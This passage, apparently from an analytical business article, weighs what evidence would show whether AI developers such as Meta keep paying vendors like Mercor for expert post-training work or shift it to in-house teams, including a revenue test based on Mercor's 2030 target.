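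Developers would seem more likely to keep buying from vendors if Meta returned to Mercor or a similar company for expert work even though it has 3,000 engineers making tasks. They would also seem more likely to do so if they ordered work from a widening range of professions and kept paying vendors more each year while their own teams grew. A rising margin at Mercor would be more ambiguous, because it could mean that customers cannot easily do without the company or only that Mercor pays its contractors less.

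The strongest evidence for the sceptics would be a leading developer's accounts showing that it spends more on its own experts than on vendors, in law or medicine as well as software. A fall in developers' payments to several vendors at once would also support their view, especially if post-training was still growing. If only one vendor lost sales, its customers might have moved to a competitor, as they did in 2025.

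Mercor's target can help show whether developers keep buying from it, provided that Mercor publishes its total revenue as well as developers' share. If that share is below a third in 2030 and total revenue is under $7.6 billion, developers will be paying Mercor less than the $2.55 billion a year implied by its forecast for the end of 2026.
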